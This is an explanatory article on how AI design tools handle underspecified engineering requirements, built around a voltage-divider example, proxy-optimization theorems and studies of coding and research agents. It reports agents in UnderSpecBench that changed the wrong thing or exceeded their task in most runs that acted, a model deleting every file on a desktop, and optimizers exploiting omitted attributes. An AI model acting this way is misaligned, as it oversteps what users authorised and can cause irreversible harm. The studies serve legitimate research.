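# How AI design tools should handle underspecified engineering requirements

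## What is an underspecified engineering requirement?

An engineering specification states what a design must do and what limits it must stay within. Nearly every specification allows more than one design, which is usually good because it leaves the engineer room to work. A specification is underspecified when several designs satisfy it but the person who asked would not find them equally acceptable. Engineers have always handled these gaps by drawing on experience or by asking. AI tools that turn written requests into designs now face the same gaps and need a policy for handling them.

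### Two resistors and three open choices

A user might ask a tool to "connect this 5 V sensor output to a 3.3 V microcontroller input". A microcontroller is a small computer on a chip, and 5 V is too much for this one. The usual cheap solution is a voltage divider, which consists of two resistors in series from the sensor output to ground, with the microcontroller input wired to the point between them. The input receives a fixed fraction of the sensor voltage, called the ratio, which equals the grounded resistor's share of the total resistance.

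Checking a divider requires three more values, which are illustrative here but would normally come from the part's data sheet. The microcontroller reads a voltage above 0.7 × 3.3 = 2.31 V as high (logic 1). A voltage above 3.6 V may damage the pin. The input also behaves like a 10 pF capacitor, which the resistors have to charge whenever the signal rises.

The noise margin is the voltage between a logic signal and the threshold at which the receiver could misread it. At a ratio of 0.50, the input gets 2.50 V, so the margin is 2.50 − 2.31 = 0.19 V. That works on the bench, but if the sensor's supply falls by 10% and its output falls with it, the input gets 2.25 V, which is below the threshold. A ratio of 0.64 gives 3.20 V and a comfortable margin of 0.89 V, but if the supply rises by 10%, the input gets 3.52 V, just 0.08 V below the damage limit. A ratio of 0.60 is a compromise that gives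 3.00 V normally, 2.70 V on a low supply and 3.30 V on a high one.

The ratio fixes only the relative size of the resistors. Their absolute size is still unspecified, and it determines how much current the divider wastes while the signal is high and how quickly the input responds. The response time depends on the time constant, which is the parallel resistance of the two resistors multiplied by the capacitance. For 20 kΩ and 30 kΩ resistors, the time constant is 12 kΩ × 10 pF, or 0.12 microseconds.

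| Upper and lower resistor | Current at 5 V | Time constant |
|---|---|---|
| 20 kΩ and 30 kΩ | 100 microamps | 0.12 microseconds |
| 200 kΩ and 300 kΩ | 10 microamps | 1.2 microseconds |
| 2 MΩ and 3 MΩ | 1 microamp | 12 microseconds |

At this ratio, the input takes about one and a half time constants to rise from zero to 2.31 V, which is nearly 18 microseconds with the largest resistors. A serial link at 115,200 bits per second allows 8.7 microseconds per bit, so the microcontroller would misread data. On a door switch, nobody would notice the delay, and the hundredfold reduction in current might matter a good deal if the device runs on a battery. All three resistor pairs can satisfy the request as worded.

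*Consequence-guided clarification* (Yang and Wang, 2026), a study of structural design from incomplete descriptions, calls each unresolved quantity a slot and each complete choice of values for all the slots a reading. The divider has at least three slots: how far the supply may drift, how fast the signal changes and how much current the circuit may draw. In one reading, the supply stays within 10%, the signal changes a few times a day and the circuit draws as little current as possible. In another, the supply is steady, the signal runs at 115,200 bits per second and current is unlimited. The two readings call for different resistors. Noise margin, speed and power are unstated dimensions here, meaning properties that the request never mentions and on which acceptable-looking designs differ.

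### Which open choices count as gaps

The request also leaves open which way round each resistor sits on the board, but that doesn't matter to anyone. *The Anatomy of Software Requirements* (Meyer, Bruel and colleagues, 2019) defines a property as relevant if it interests a stakeholder, someone who may affect the project or be affected by it. Its example of an irrelevant property is the exact position of a particular instruction in a compiled program. In the paper's terms, a "lack" is a relevant property that should have a requirement but has none. The definition of relevance is sound but awkward for a tool to apply, because it depends on facts about people that the text alone does not contain.

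Calculation can sometimes show which missing details matter. In one of Yang and Wang's tasks, the source left open both the height and the width of a load on a structure. With both unknown, even the best design they had computed could have 671% more compliance (roughly, springiness) under some interpretation of the source than the best design for that interpretation. Learning the width did not reduce this worst case at all, while learning the height brought it below 0.1%. The requirement therefore needed to specify the height but could safely leave the width open, even though the two omissions looked alike in the text.

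Yang and Wang repeated the exercise on 36 tasks reconstructed from published research examples. For each task, they took the default reading, the one a tool would adopt if it did not ask, and tested the resulting design under the other readings. In 26 tasks, its compliance was more than 5% worse than that of the best known design for at least one of those readings. Yang and Wang chose underspecified examples and wrote the lists of readings themselves, so this proportion does not estimate how often everyday requests go wrong. They also compared only compliance, and a choice that hardly affects stiffness may still affect what a part costs to make.

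### Kinds of gap

"Incomplete" is a loose word for several defects that need different repairs.

The simplest kind of underspecified requirement omits a value that the reader can tell is needed, such as the supply tolerance of the divider. *VeriLadder* (Rajabi, Yang and Patnaik, 2026), a study of written instructions for digital circuits, gives the example "Design a debouncer for a push button." A debouncer suppresses the flicker of a mechanical contact. The reader must guess how long the input has to stay still, whether a press gives a high or a low output, and what the output shows after a reset, even though nothing in the request is false or ambiguous. When a language model graded the instructions in a public dataset from 1 to 5, 73% scored 3 or less on completeness, a worse result than on any other quality. An older language model had written those instructions, so the percentage may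 not apply to specifications written by engineers. Where completeness was the only weak grade, a second model working from the text alone rebuilt an equivalent circuit 54.9% of the time, compared with 76.4% where no grade was weak.

An ambiguous phrase supplies information, but that information has more than one meaning. One instruction in the same dataset asks for a circuit with four inputs that outputs 1 "when the input is a multiple of 3". If the input is read as a binary number, 1100 is twelve, and the output should be 1. The code that accompanies the instruction adds the four digits, gets two, and outputs 0. Rajabi and colleagues had a model rebuild the circuit five times, and all five attempts read the input as a number. A reader can therefore be misled by an ambiguity without noticing it, and agreement among several attempts is weak evidence that the text was clear. The divider request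 is also ambiguous, because "sensor output" could mean a logic signal, as the example assumes, or an analogue voltage anywhere between 0 and 5 V, where accuracy would matter and noise margin in this sense would not.

An unstated quality is an entire aspect of the design that the text never mentions. Requirements engineers, who specialise in finding out and recording what a system must do, usually discuss these qualities as non-functional requirements. *Glossary of Requirements Engineering Terminology* (Glinz, 2025) defines a functional requirement as one that concerns a result or behaviour that a function of the system must provide. Non-functional requirements include quality requirements, such as reliability, speed or maintainability (how easily people can later understand, repair and change the design), and constraints, which further narrow the choice of solutions. "A high at the sensor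 reads as a high at the microcontroller" is a functional requirement, while a limit on current and an instruction to use only two resistors are non-functional.

The line between functional and non-functional requirements is less clear than the names suggest. Glinz's earlier paper, *On Non-Functional Requirements*, rejects the common rule that functional requirements state what a system does and non-functional ones how it does it. The same security need can be written as "prevent any unauthorized access", which is regarded as non-functional, or as a demand for user names and passwords, which is functional. *Are "Non-functional" Requirements really Non-functional?* (Eckhardt, Vogelsang and Méndez Fernández, 2016) classified 530 supposedly non-functional requirements from 11 industrial specifications and found that most of them described behaviour. A design tool would therefore be wrong to treat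 non-functional requirements as refinements to add once the functional design is done. For example, a sensor with too little noise margin sometimes gives the wrong reading.

Contradictions and impossible demands are a different problem, because no acceptable design exists. A contradiction is visible in the text, as when one page gives the pin's limit as 3.6 V and another describes the pin as safe at 5 V. An impossible demand can be consistent on paper. For example, a request for a two-resistor divider that draws at most 1 microamp and has a time constant of 1 microsecond contains no conflicting sentences. But 1 microamp at 5 V requires at least 5 MΩ in total, and at any ratio that keeps the input between 2.31 V and 3.6 V, the time constant is then at least 10 microseconds. In structural design, Yang and Wang (2026) point out in *From topology-optimization brief to solver-checked release*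 that a brief may describe a mechanism with no static equilibrium even when an AI agent has transcribed it correctly. No choice of default can satisfy such a request, so somebody has to give up a requirement.

### Why specifications leave things out

Requirements are underspecified partly because writing takes time, and people who know each other's work would find most of a full specification tedious. Gervasi, Gacitua and colleagues (2013), in *Unpacking tacit knowledge for requirements engineering*, describe leaving things unsaid as a way to save effort that works as long as both sides share the same understanding. Confusion follows when they don't, as is often the case between people from different professions.

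Writing a specification more carefully does not necessarily close its gaps. In 1969 the computer scientist Peter Naur published a short text-processing problem with a program and a proof that the program was correct. John Goodenough and Susan Gerhart later found seven errors in the program, blamed them partly on the specification, and wrote a longer and much more careful one. In 1985 Bertrand Meyer found six of the seven defects on his list of specifiers' sins in that careful version. *On formalism in specifications* (2016), a summary of his article, recounts this history. One of the defects was silence, which *Object-oriented requirements* (2019), following Meyer, defines as a feature of the problem that no element of the text covers. Meyer thought that ever longer prose only made matters worse, and recommended a short description backed by a mathematical one.

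Experts also omit what they know too well. This is one form of tacit knowledge, which people hold but do not put into words. A customer may keep something back for advantage, fail to see that it is worth mentioning, try to explain it and fail, or not realise that they know it (Sawyer, Gervasi and Nuseibeh, 2011, *Unknown knowns*). *Mitigating Risks in Software Development through Effective Requirements Engineering* (2023) adds the ordinary case of experts who skip whatever they consider common sense. An engineer who has spent years on battery devices may not think to write that a new one should draw almost no power. It is hard to establish how often such omissions cause trouble. *The State-of-Practice in Requirements Elicitation* (2021), an interview study at 12 companies, lists tacit knowledge among the difficulties of gathering requirements, but none of the earlier studies used for comparison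 had reported it. The problem may be rarer than the theory suggests, though interviewees would also be slow to name it.

Users don't form other preferences clearly until they have something to look at, so questions asked at the start can't elicit them. *tl;dr* (2024) notes that stakeholders often struggle to say what they want from a software product before they use it. In *The Impact of GenAI on the Future of Requirements Engineering*, Breaux and Singhal (2026) trace this point back to Winston Royce, who argued in 1970 that testing was the first time anyone experienced the requirements instead of analysing them.

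Design theory, which separates a design's function (what it is for) from its behaviour and structure, suggests one more reason. Yang and Wang observe that the specifications in their solver-checked system record structure and required behaviour but not function. For example, they record where a load acts but not why. The divider request also omits function, naming only two things to connect. If it had included "so that the alarm still works after two years on one battery", an engineer could have filled most of the slots without help.

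### What an AI design tool can do about a gap

Here, an AI design tool is a language model that writes something a computer can execute (program code, a script that draws a part in computer-aided design software, or the input file for a solver) and often runs simulators on the result. In Yang and Wang's system, the model drafts a specification for a structural part, fixed rules check the draft, and a solver works out where the material should go. In *TO-Master* (2026), the agent must check the supports and loads and get the user's confirmation before starting an optimization. Guo, Li and colleagues, in *Toward Engineering AGI*, built 101 tasks for such models across nine engineering fields and graded the designs by simulation because there was no single right answer to compare them with. For example, infinitely many controllers can hold a stirred tank at its required temperature within the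 stated limits.

These tools have particular trouble with tacit knowledge. Breaux and Singhal argue that needs nobody spoke or wrote down are unlikely to appear in the text that models learn from, so models will probably do badly on questions about them. They infer this from how accuracy varies with training data rather than measuring it directly, but the inference is plausible. They also expect that as agents make implementation easier, engineers will put more of their effort into stating requirements and checking results.

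A circuit simulator cannot run without a value for each resistor. Before a design tool can test anything, it therefore has to choose any necessary numbers that the user left out. If it does so without telling the user, the number it chooses is a silent default, and the user may never learn that there was a choice. If the tool notices the gap, which is itself difficult, it has three better responses.

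An AI design tool can ask for clarification with a question whose answer supplies a missing detail of the requirement, such as "How fast does this signal change?" Answering takes some of the user's attention, and the question helps only if the user knows the answer.

An AI design tool can choose a conservative default, a value that limits the harm if the tool has misjudged the situation, and tell the user what it chose. For a voltage divider, that might be 20 kΩ and 30 kΩ, which keeps the voltage in range when the supply drifts by 10% and is fast enough for most signals. If the guess is wrong, the divider wastes 100 microamps, which could be a nuisance in a battery-powered device but won't destroy anything. Engineering practice helps with this choice because it supplies some requirements that nobody needs to write down.

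Or the tool can show alternatives, such as a table of the three resistor pairs with the current and delay for each. The user has more to read, but someone who had never thought about the battery can see that there is a decision to make.

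## Why can a design meet every stated requirement and still be wrong?

Sometimes a gap in a specification does harm by chance. A designer who picks one of the three resistor pairs in the table above without considering speed has a one-in-three chance of choosing a pair that is too slow for the serial link.

The same gap in the requirements leads to a worse design when an optimizer, a program that searches for the design with the best score, chooses the parts. Suppose it has to minimise the divider's current, keep a high signal between 2.31 V and 3.6 V, and use resistors of up to 10 MΩ. It would choose two 10 MΩ resistors, which draw only 0.25 microamps. Their ratio of 0.50 meets the requirement but leaves too little noise margin for a 10% drop in supply. The time constant is 50 microseconds, so the input takes about 130 microseconds to reach the threshold, which is as long as 15 bits on the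 serial link. The optimizer would make this choice every time. If the catalogue went up to 100 MΩ, it would choose 100 MΩ resistors, and the circuit would be ten times slower.

Speed suffers because lowering the current slows the design. At a ratio of 0.60, the current in microamps multiplied by the time constant in microseconds is always 12, so halving the current doubles the time constant. A random choice can fall anywhere along that trade-off, but a search for low current always leads to a slow design.

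### What happens to the attributes nobody mentioned

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this effect mathematically. In the model, a person cares about L attributes of the world, and their utility (how good the situation is for them overall) rises with each one. A machine optimizes a proxy objective that depends on only J of those attributes, where J < L. The state s, which lists the values of all the attributes, must satisfy a resource constraint C(s) ≤ 0, where C increases strictly in every attribute. Raising any attribute therefore uses up some of a shared budget, so the machine can't keep raising them all. Each attribute also has a lower bound.

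The divider fits this model if the attributes are speed and low current, both measured on a logarithmic scale. The fixed product of 12 then becomes a fixed sum, so raising one attribute lowers the other by the same amount.

Their Theorem 1 shows that if a machine improves its proxy until the state settles, every attribute the proxy omits ends at its lower bound. If one omitted attribute were still above its bound, the machine could lower it slightly. Because the constraint increases in every attribute, this would leave room to raise an attribute that the proxy includes. The proxy score depends on the attribute that rose but not on the one that fell, so the score would increase, which means the state hadn't settled.

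This isn't always harmful. If the largest resistor in the drawer is 300 kΩ, even the slowest divider responds within the time of one bit on the serial link. Theorem 2 gives the condition for real harm. For every level of utility u, the set of feasible states worth at least u must be compact, which here means closed and bounded. Loosely, a large enough change in any direction must be impossible or undesirable. When this holds, fully optimizing any proxy that omits an attribute will bring utility to or below any given level, however low, provided an unmentioned attribute can fall far enough. The condition is also necessary. Where it fails, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell construct an incomplete proxy that a machine can optimize fully while utility keeps returning to an acceptable level.

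The condition usually holds because of diminishing returns. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility gained per unit of the constraint used up. The condition holds if every sensitivity falls towards zero as its attribute grows, utility and constraint are both sums of separate terms, and each attribute always uses some minimum amount of the budget. Returns on battery life diminish in roughly this way. A 220 mAh battery feeding only the divider lasts three months at 100 microamps, two and a half years at 10, and 25 years at 1, which is longer than most batteries last on a shelf. Reducing the current to 0.25 microamps gains the user nothing, but the optimizer would still give up speed to do it.

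Their example is a system that recommends content. Its utility is the sum of four attributes (advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being), whose squares may not add up to more than 100. Utility is highest, at 20, when each attribute is 5. If the proxy includes only revenue and engagement, and no attribute can fall below zero, the machine raises those two to 7.07 each and reduces the others to zero, which lowers utility to 14.1. In their simulation, utility rose at first, levelled off and then fell below its starting value, whichever two attributes the proxy contained.

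### When the theorems do not apply

The theorems describe where optimization ends up if it runs to completion, but a tool that tries five designs and keeps the best may stop while the proxy and the user's utility are still rising together. This makes a weak optimizer safer than a strong one with the same incomplete specification.

The proof also assumes that the machine can free up budget by lowering one attribute. Often, however, improving one attribute also improves another. If the stated goal for the divider is speed, the optimizer picks small resistors, which also make the input less sensitive to the small current that leaks through the microcontroller's pin. This improves accuracy at no extra cost, though nobody asked for it. A leak of 0.1 microamps shifts the voltage by about 1 millivolt with the 20 kΩ and 30 kΩ pair, but by 120 millivolts with 2 MΩ and 3 MΩ.

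One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose is to hold every unmentioned attribute at its present value, so that any gain in a proxy built from the user's utility is a real gain. That could work for revising an existing product, whose properties a tool can measure once someone lists them, but a new design has no present values to hold.

The other remedy is to keep changing the proxy. If the proxy always contains the attributes with the highest sensitivities, and the machine lowers an unmentioned attribute only to raise a mentioned one, small steps improve utility, but the person has to update the proxy before the state moves too far. If the machine might also lower unmentioned attributes for no gain, the only safe policy in the worst case is to switch it off immediately. When the two remedies are combined, the machine trades only the most and least sensitive attributes against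 each other, holds the rest fixed, and repeats this with a new pair each time. It then converges on the best state, provided that utility is concave and the constraint is convex.

### Evidence from structures and circuits

Yang and Wang found a severe physical case in their October 2026 study of structural design. They optimized a cantilever, a beam fixed at one end, to be as stiff as possible for a load at mid-height, with material filling a fixed share of the available space. They then moved the load without changing the design. The table gives the design's excess compliance relative to the best known design for the moved load, so 0.05 means 5% more compliance.

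| Cantilever | Share of material | Solid strip at loaded edge | Load moved to 0.35 of height | Load moved to 0.2 of height |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional | 15% | No | 718 | 6,108 |
| Two-dimensional | 40% | No | 2,075 | 17,243 |
| Two-dimensional | 40% | Yes | 0.042 | 0.143 |
| Three-dimensional | 15% | No | 400 | 17,665 |

Material on the loaded edge away from the load adds little stiffness for that load, so the optimizer can do better by placing it elsewhere. If the load then moves, it can press on empty space, where a real load would have no support. The huge values are not physical percentages, because their size depends on the artificial stiffness the solver gives empty space, which is one millionth that of solid material. Comparing the two 40% designs is still informative because they differ only in a solid strip two elements thick. A specification that required the strip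 would have prevented most of the harm without stating exactly where the load would act.

This kind of mistake can't show up in the score. In a smaller example, Yang and Wang divide one unit of material between two springs, each as stiff as the cube of its share. The forces on them are θ² and (1 − θ)², where θ, a number between 0 and 1, is missing from the specification. For any θ, the best design gives the first spring a share of θ and has a compliance of exactly 1. A tool that guesses θ = 0.5 will therefore report the same perfect score as one given the right value. If θ is actually 0.2, the design based on the guess has a compliance of 3.29, which is 229% above the optimum.

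*An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes a much older experiment on a real chip, a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), in which software sets what each cell does and how the cells connect. Thompson wanted a circuit that could tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz one using 100 cells and no clock. A genetic algorithm started from 50 random configurations, tested each on the chip, and bred the next generation mostly from the better ones. The score measured how much the average output voltage differed between the two tones. After about 4,100 generations, the best circuit distinguished the tones perfectly.

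Only 32 cells contributed to the circuit's performance, and some of those had no wired path to the output. Performance still fell when Thompson fixed the outputs of the cells without a path at constant values, probably because they normally affected their neighbours through the power supply or by electromagnetic coupling. The circuit could measure time only through the natural behaviour of its components, which varies with temperature. It worked perfectly over the range of about 10 °C in which it had evolved. When Thompson heated the chip to 43.0 °C, the output for the faster tone occasionally dropped to the wrong voltage for a moment, and cooling the chip to 23.5 °C caused similar errors for the slower tone.

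Thompson suspected the circuit would also fail on another chip of the same type. To investigate, he moved the evolved population to a different part of the same chip, where the best circuit lost about 7% of its score. Another member of the population came within 0.1% of perfect there, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. He proposed evolving future circuits on about ten chips at once, from separate batches and held at different temperatures.

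The experiment is weaker evidence for the theorems than it may appear, because it does not show that temperature tolerance and a high score competed for limited resources. The circuit may have lacked temperature tolerance only because the score did not reward it. The circuit even did well on one unstated property, giving a steady, correct output at its normal temperature for every frequency below 1.6 kHz and above 4.5 kHz, although the score involved only two frequencies.

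Chip designers have long dealt with such variation by simulating a circuit at several "corners". *PPAAS* (2025), a study of automatic circuit sizing, describes process corners as combinations of fast, slow and typical transistors, which reflect inconsistencies in manufacturing. Designers combine these with changes in supply voltage and temperature. *PVTSizing 2.0* (2026) tests some circuits under 45 conditions.

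*SABLE* (2026), a system in which a language model adjusts the transistor sizes of an amplifier, sets a lower gain target when the design is tested at several corners. The target is 50 dB (an amplification of about 316 times) at a single corner and 45 dB (about 178 times) at the worst of three. The developers also tried five corners, but they left out the one with slow transistors, low temperature and low supply voltage because no sizes within the permitted ranges kept the gain up there. A specification that mentioned only typical conditions would not have revealed this problem.

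In *Spicing up Genetic Netlist Generation with LLMs*, Uhlich, Gençer and colleagues (2026) evolved small transistor circuits that classify iris flowers from petal and sepal measurements. They scored each candidate on its average over 17 corners, partly to keep the search from exploiting flaws in the simulator's idealised transistors. The best circuit classified 93.3% of test flowers correctly at the typical corner and 85.9% on average over all 17. Both figures are for the same circuit, so they don't show how much accuracy a circuit tuned only at the typical corner would have lost, though it could well have been more. The scoring also penalised faults such as a wire connected to nothing, which a human designer would hardly expect a list of requirements to mention.

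### Code that passes its tests

In software, the stated requirement is often a set of tests, and tests rarely cover maintainability. Yet in two industry workshops on code written by language models, practitioners put maintainability and readability first (Sun, Ståhl and colleagues, 2025, *Quality Assurance of LLM-generated Code*).

*Needle in the Repo* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often code that passes its tests is badly structured. The researchers wrote 21 small C++ projects, each with a requested change, and ran 23 configurations of AI models and agents on them. Hidden tests checked whether the change worked, and a hidden structural check looked for a particular weakness, such as duplicated logic. Of the 483 results, 64 (13.3%) passed every functional test but failed the structural check. Those 64 were about 27% of the results that passed every functional test.

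In one task, an addition function had to support one type of number, then three, then four. One general definition would have covered them all, but 17 of the 23 configurations wrote a separate copy for each type. Some programmers would accept four one-line copies, so the result depends partly on the researchers' taste.

In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) measured whether the next change to a piece of code succeeded. They took existing programming tasks, removed the bodies of the relevant functions, and had an AI agent rewrite them. They kept only the versions that passed the tests for the original behaviour. The same agent then had to make a further change, once starting from its own version and once from the human one. Across four models and four benchmarks, agents succeeded less often when starting from agent code in 12 of the 16 combinations.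 The largest drop was about 13 percentage points, from 45.2% to 32.0%. The average drop was about 4 points for fixing bugs and 8 for reorganising code.

Each combination ran only once, and one benchmark supplied 16 shared tasks, so the individual differences are noisy. The overall pattern is more convincing. In 64.3% of the 454 cases where the change succeeded on only one version, that version was the human code.

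Standard measures of the first version's complexity and length did not predict which version would do better. The way the code handled invalid input and errors was a more useful clue. For instance, an agent's function might return an empty value where the human's would report an error. When the agent's version differed in this way, the odds that only the human version would support the next change were 1.83 times as high. But Patel and colleagues could trace only about a fifth of the failures they examined to such a difference. They also tested how well agents maintain code, and human programmers might struggle with different things.

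The damage may accumulate. In *SlopCodeBench*, Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) had agents extend their own programs across 36 problems, divided into 196 stages, with instructions that described only outward behaviour. "Erosion", the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions with too many branches, rose in 77% of runs and was on average twice as high as in 473 human-written Python projects. Prompts that asked for better quality made the initial code cleaner but did not slow the decline. However, the best agent passed all the tests at only 14.8% of the stages, so much of this code had functional faults as well.

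None of these studies establishes whether training models to pass tests has reduced maintainability, as Theorem 1 would suggest, or whether the models just overlooked it. *Efficient Interns or Senior Engineers* (Saad, Chen and colleagues, 2025) offers some support for the second explanation. It tested whether models could recognise excessive coupling, where parts of a program depend on each other so much that changing one means changing others. On a scale where 1 is perfect, GPT-5 Nano scored 0.918 when asked to confirm a possible case named in the question, but 0.230 when given only the code and asked to find the coupling itself. A model can evidently recognise a problem when asked about it and still miss it when nobody mentions it, though these models were judging code the researchers had prepared and may behave differently when writing their own.

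## What do AI tools do now when a specification is silent?

Companies that train language models have had to decide what a model should do when a user leaves something out, and some publish their rules. Researchers have measured what models actually do when this happens in writing tasks, research reports, software and digital circuits.

### What developers tell their models

OpenAI (2025) sets out how its models should behave in a public document called the Model Spec. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, thezvi's commentary on the February 2025 version, lists one of its rules as "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate". Following this rule means weighing the harm a wrong assumption could do against the delay of asking. For the divider, a wrong guess about speed does very little harm if the user is building one circuit on a bench and can swap two resistors, but much more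 if the user is about to order ten thousand boards.

OpenAI also wants the model to work out which of its actions are sensitive to assumptions about the user's goals. In its example of a failure, a user says "clean up my desktop" and the model deletes every file on it. Yang and Wang ran a numerical version of the same test when they calculated which load details mattered.

The rule about questions is only a guideline, the weakest kind of rule in the Spec, so a model may set it aside because of context alone. A company that builds a design tool on the model and demands a finished circuit file every time could therefore turn off the questions without meaning to. The default in OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* was "Ask clarifying questions when necessary", but the later version put stating an assumption first. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an update in August 2026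 clarified how models should handle false premises. In a design tool, a false premise could be a user's claim that a 3.6 V pin is safe at 5 V.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for its model Claude, and Anthropic uses it in training. Anthropic wants Claude to attend to standards that a response should meet even when the user has not stated them. Nobody who asks for a divider wants one that fails when the supply drops by 10%, so a tool can meet that standard without asking. The approach helps less with the choice between speed and battery life, because users differ on it and no general standard settles it.

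Instructions for coding agents can be stricter. The security company Trail of Bits publishes *Ask Questions If Underspecified*, a set of instructions for agents to load when a request is unclear. The agent must ask only as many questions as it needs to avoid wrong work, and must not start implementing until the user has dealt with the essential ones. It can skip this step if a quick, low-risk look at the existing material would answer the questions. That exception suits software, where a project's files record many earlier decisions, but a tool designing a new divider may have nothing to look at except the request.

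All of this describes what developers want. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI says that the Spec is partly a target it trains its models towards and tests them against, and that the models do not yet follow it perfectly.

### How often a default happens to be right

Models meet many requirements that nobody gave them. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) collected 20 plausible requirements for each of three jobs: explaining code, advising travellers and writing product descriptions. Each prompt stated ten of the job's requirements and left out the other ten. Scripts and a language model checked the outputs against all 20. In 41.1% of cases, a model met an omitted requirement more than 98% of the time.

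The success rate was 70.7% for format requirements, such as opening with a summary, but only 22.9% for conditional requirements, which apply only in some situations, such as warning a traveller about the weather. Many engineering requirements are conditional. For example, the divider has to be fast if it carries serial data and save current if it runs on a battery. Current models would probably do better overall, since the models in this experiment are old by now and the reasoning model among them guessed best. It is less clear that they would close the gap between format and conditional requirements.

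A default that happens to meet an unstated requirement is also less dependable than an instruction. Yang and colleagues compared successive versions of GPT-4o and Llama 3 and found that accuracy fell by more than 20% on 5.9% of omitted requirements, almost twice the rate for stated ones. One small update made GPT-4o 48% less likely to produce skimmable text. Scores on omitted requirements also varied more than twice as much from one prompt to another as scores on stated ones.

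A company selling a divider tool would face the same risk. Suppose the underlying model tends to choose 20 kΩ and 30 kΩ, and the company never writes this down because the results look fine. After an update, the model could tend to choose 2 MΩ and 3 MΩ instead. Its designs would still meet every stated requirement, and the company might first learn of the problem from a customer whose serial link doesn't work.

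These models' accuracy on stated requirements could fall by 19% as the prompt came to include more of them, so writing everything down is not an easy fix for them. Yang and colleagues raised accuracy by 4.8% on average over other methods, using software that tested each requirement and adjusted the prompt accordingly. One version included only the requirements that the model needed to be given, which made its prompts up to 43% shorter.

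### Research agents that carry on regardless

Those experiments scored what the models produced, so they don't show whether a model noticed a gap. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) investigated this in deep research agents, which search the web repeatedly and write a long report with citations. They took questions from three benchmarks and removed the scope (such as a period, place or population), the exact technical terms, the user's preferences about the answer, or all three. They had found the same omissions in three junior researchers' first drafts of real questions.

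They then sorted the responses by whether the agent asked the user, stated an assumption and continued, or showed no sign of noticing the missing detail. The table gives the range across the three benchmarks for questions with all such details removed.

| Agent | Asked | Stated an assumption | Showed no awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu-8B | 0.2–1.0% | 12.6–51.0% | 48.0–87.2% |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 12.6–18.1% | 7.6–32.6% | 54.7–74.3% |
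| Tongyi-DR | 0.5–2.0% | 6.0–18.0% | 80.0–92.8% |

The resulting reports were well sourced but often answered a different question. Scores for meeting the user's original need fell by 26% to 65%, while citations supported the agents' claims about as often as before, so checking the references would not have revealed the problem. For example, one question was about an inhaled drug for bleeding after a tonsil operation. Without the mention of tonsils, DR Tulu wrote mostly about bleeding in the lungs, and its score halved.

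Stating an assumption did not prevent the loss of quality either. In three of the four conditions, agents that stated one lost more quality than agents that did not notice the gap. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents may notice mainly the worst gaps, in which case the comparison is unfair to stated assumptions. The comparison also misses the benefit of stating an assumption, which is that the user can correct it, because the researchers scored the first report without giving anyone that chance.

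### What coding agents recover and what they miss

A coding agent can often fill a gap by reading the project it is working on. Zhou, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-RPG*, measured how well this works on 163 bug fixes and new features from 31 Python and Java projects. For each one, they used the surrounding discussion, the developer's finished change and the tests to reconstruct what the request had left implicit. A typical request left four or five points implicit. In one, a user complained that importing tab-separated files stripped spaces from the ends of the text, but didn't mention that comma-separated files had to behave as before.

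Three agents (Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode), each paired with six recent models, resolved 31.5% of the tasks on average. For most pairings, the most common cause of failure was that the agent did not infer an implicit requirement. These failures made up 24.5% to 46.0% of all runs, successful and unsuccessful, depending on the pairing.

The agents were best at recovering the intent and scope of a request. They were worse at recovering the project's conventions for structuring and naming code, and the detailed meaning of its data structures. Codex recovered 42.0% of the points about structure and 41.9% of those about data. Claude Code was also weakest on structure, at 54.2%. Their plans were also uneven. Claude Code's covered 79.7% of the points about where to make a change and 64.5% of those about how to make it, but only 41.6% of those about constraints and checking the result. OpenCode's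 coverage fell from 43.8% to 24.8%.

Structure and naming matter most to whoever edits the code next, so these results fit the earlier findings about maintainability. An agent can understand what the user wants and still miss the project's conventions. The percentages may make the agents look somewhat worse than they are, because Zhou and colleagues drew their reference answers partly from the finished change, which may include choices nobody could have inferred beforehand. The agents also had no user to consult, so the study measures how well they infer missing details, not whether they would have asked.

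*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) varied how much information was missing from prompts. Its benchmark, UnderSpecBench, does not test design. It covers operations on live systems, such as deleting an old branch or rolling back a release, which agents carry out in isolated simulations. Its 2,208 prompts, drawn from 69 task families, differ in how clearly they state the action, the target and the possible damage. In between 55.8% and 67.8% of the runs in which agents acted, they changed the wrong thing or did more than the task required.

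The finding that transfers best to design is that the stakes barely affected how often agents acted. They acted in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would stay contained and in 64.0% when it would spread through a shared system and be hard to undo. Any tool that took into account the harm a wrong assumption could cause should have shown a much larger difference.

### Ambiguous circuit descriptions

The closest evidence to the divider comes from digital circuits. Engineers usually describe these circuits in register-transfer-level (RTL) code, which specifies the registers that store values and the logic between them. *Understanding and Mitigating Errors of LLM-Generated RTL Code* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) had five models write RTL code for the 156 problems in the VerilogEval benchmark, and examined all 306 faulty designs by hand. It traced 39 of them, about 13%, to ambiguous descriptions.

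| Model | Faulty designs | Involving an ambiguous description | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 17 | 5 | 29% |
| CodeV-R1-RL-Qwen-7B | 52 | 5 | 10% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 65 | 8 | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 83 | 10 | 12% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 89 | 11 | 12% |

The strongest model has the largest share because it made far fewer mistakes of other kinds. GPT-3.5 Turbo produced 43 designs that showed a poor understanding of circuits, while DeepSeek produced 6. Even a model that understands circuits well can't learn from the text which of two meanings the writer intended. Five designs is a small number to base this on, but the reasoning would hold without them.

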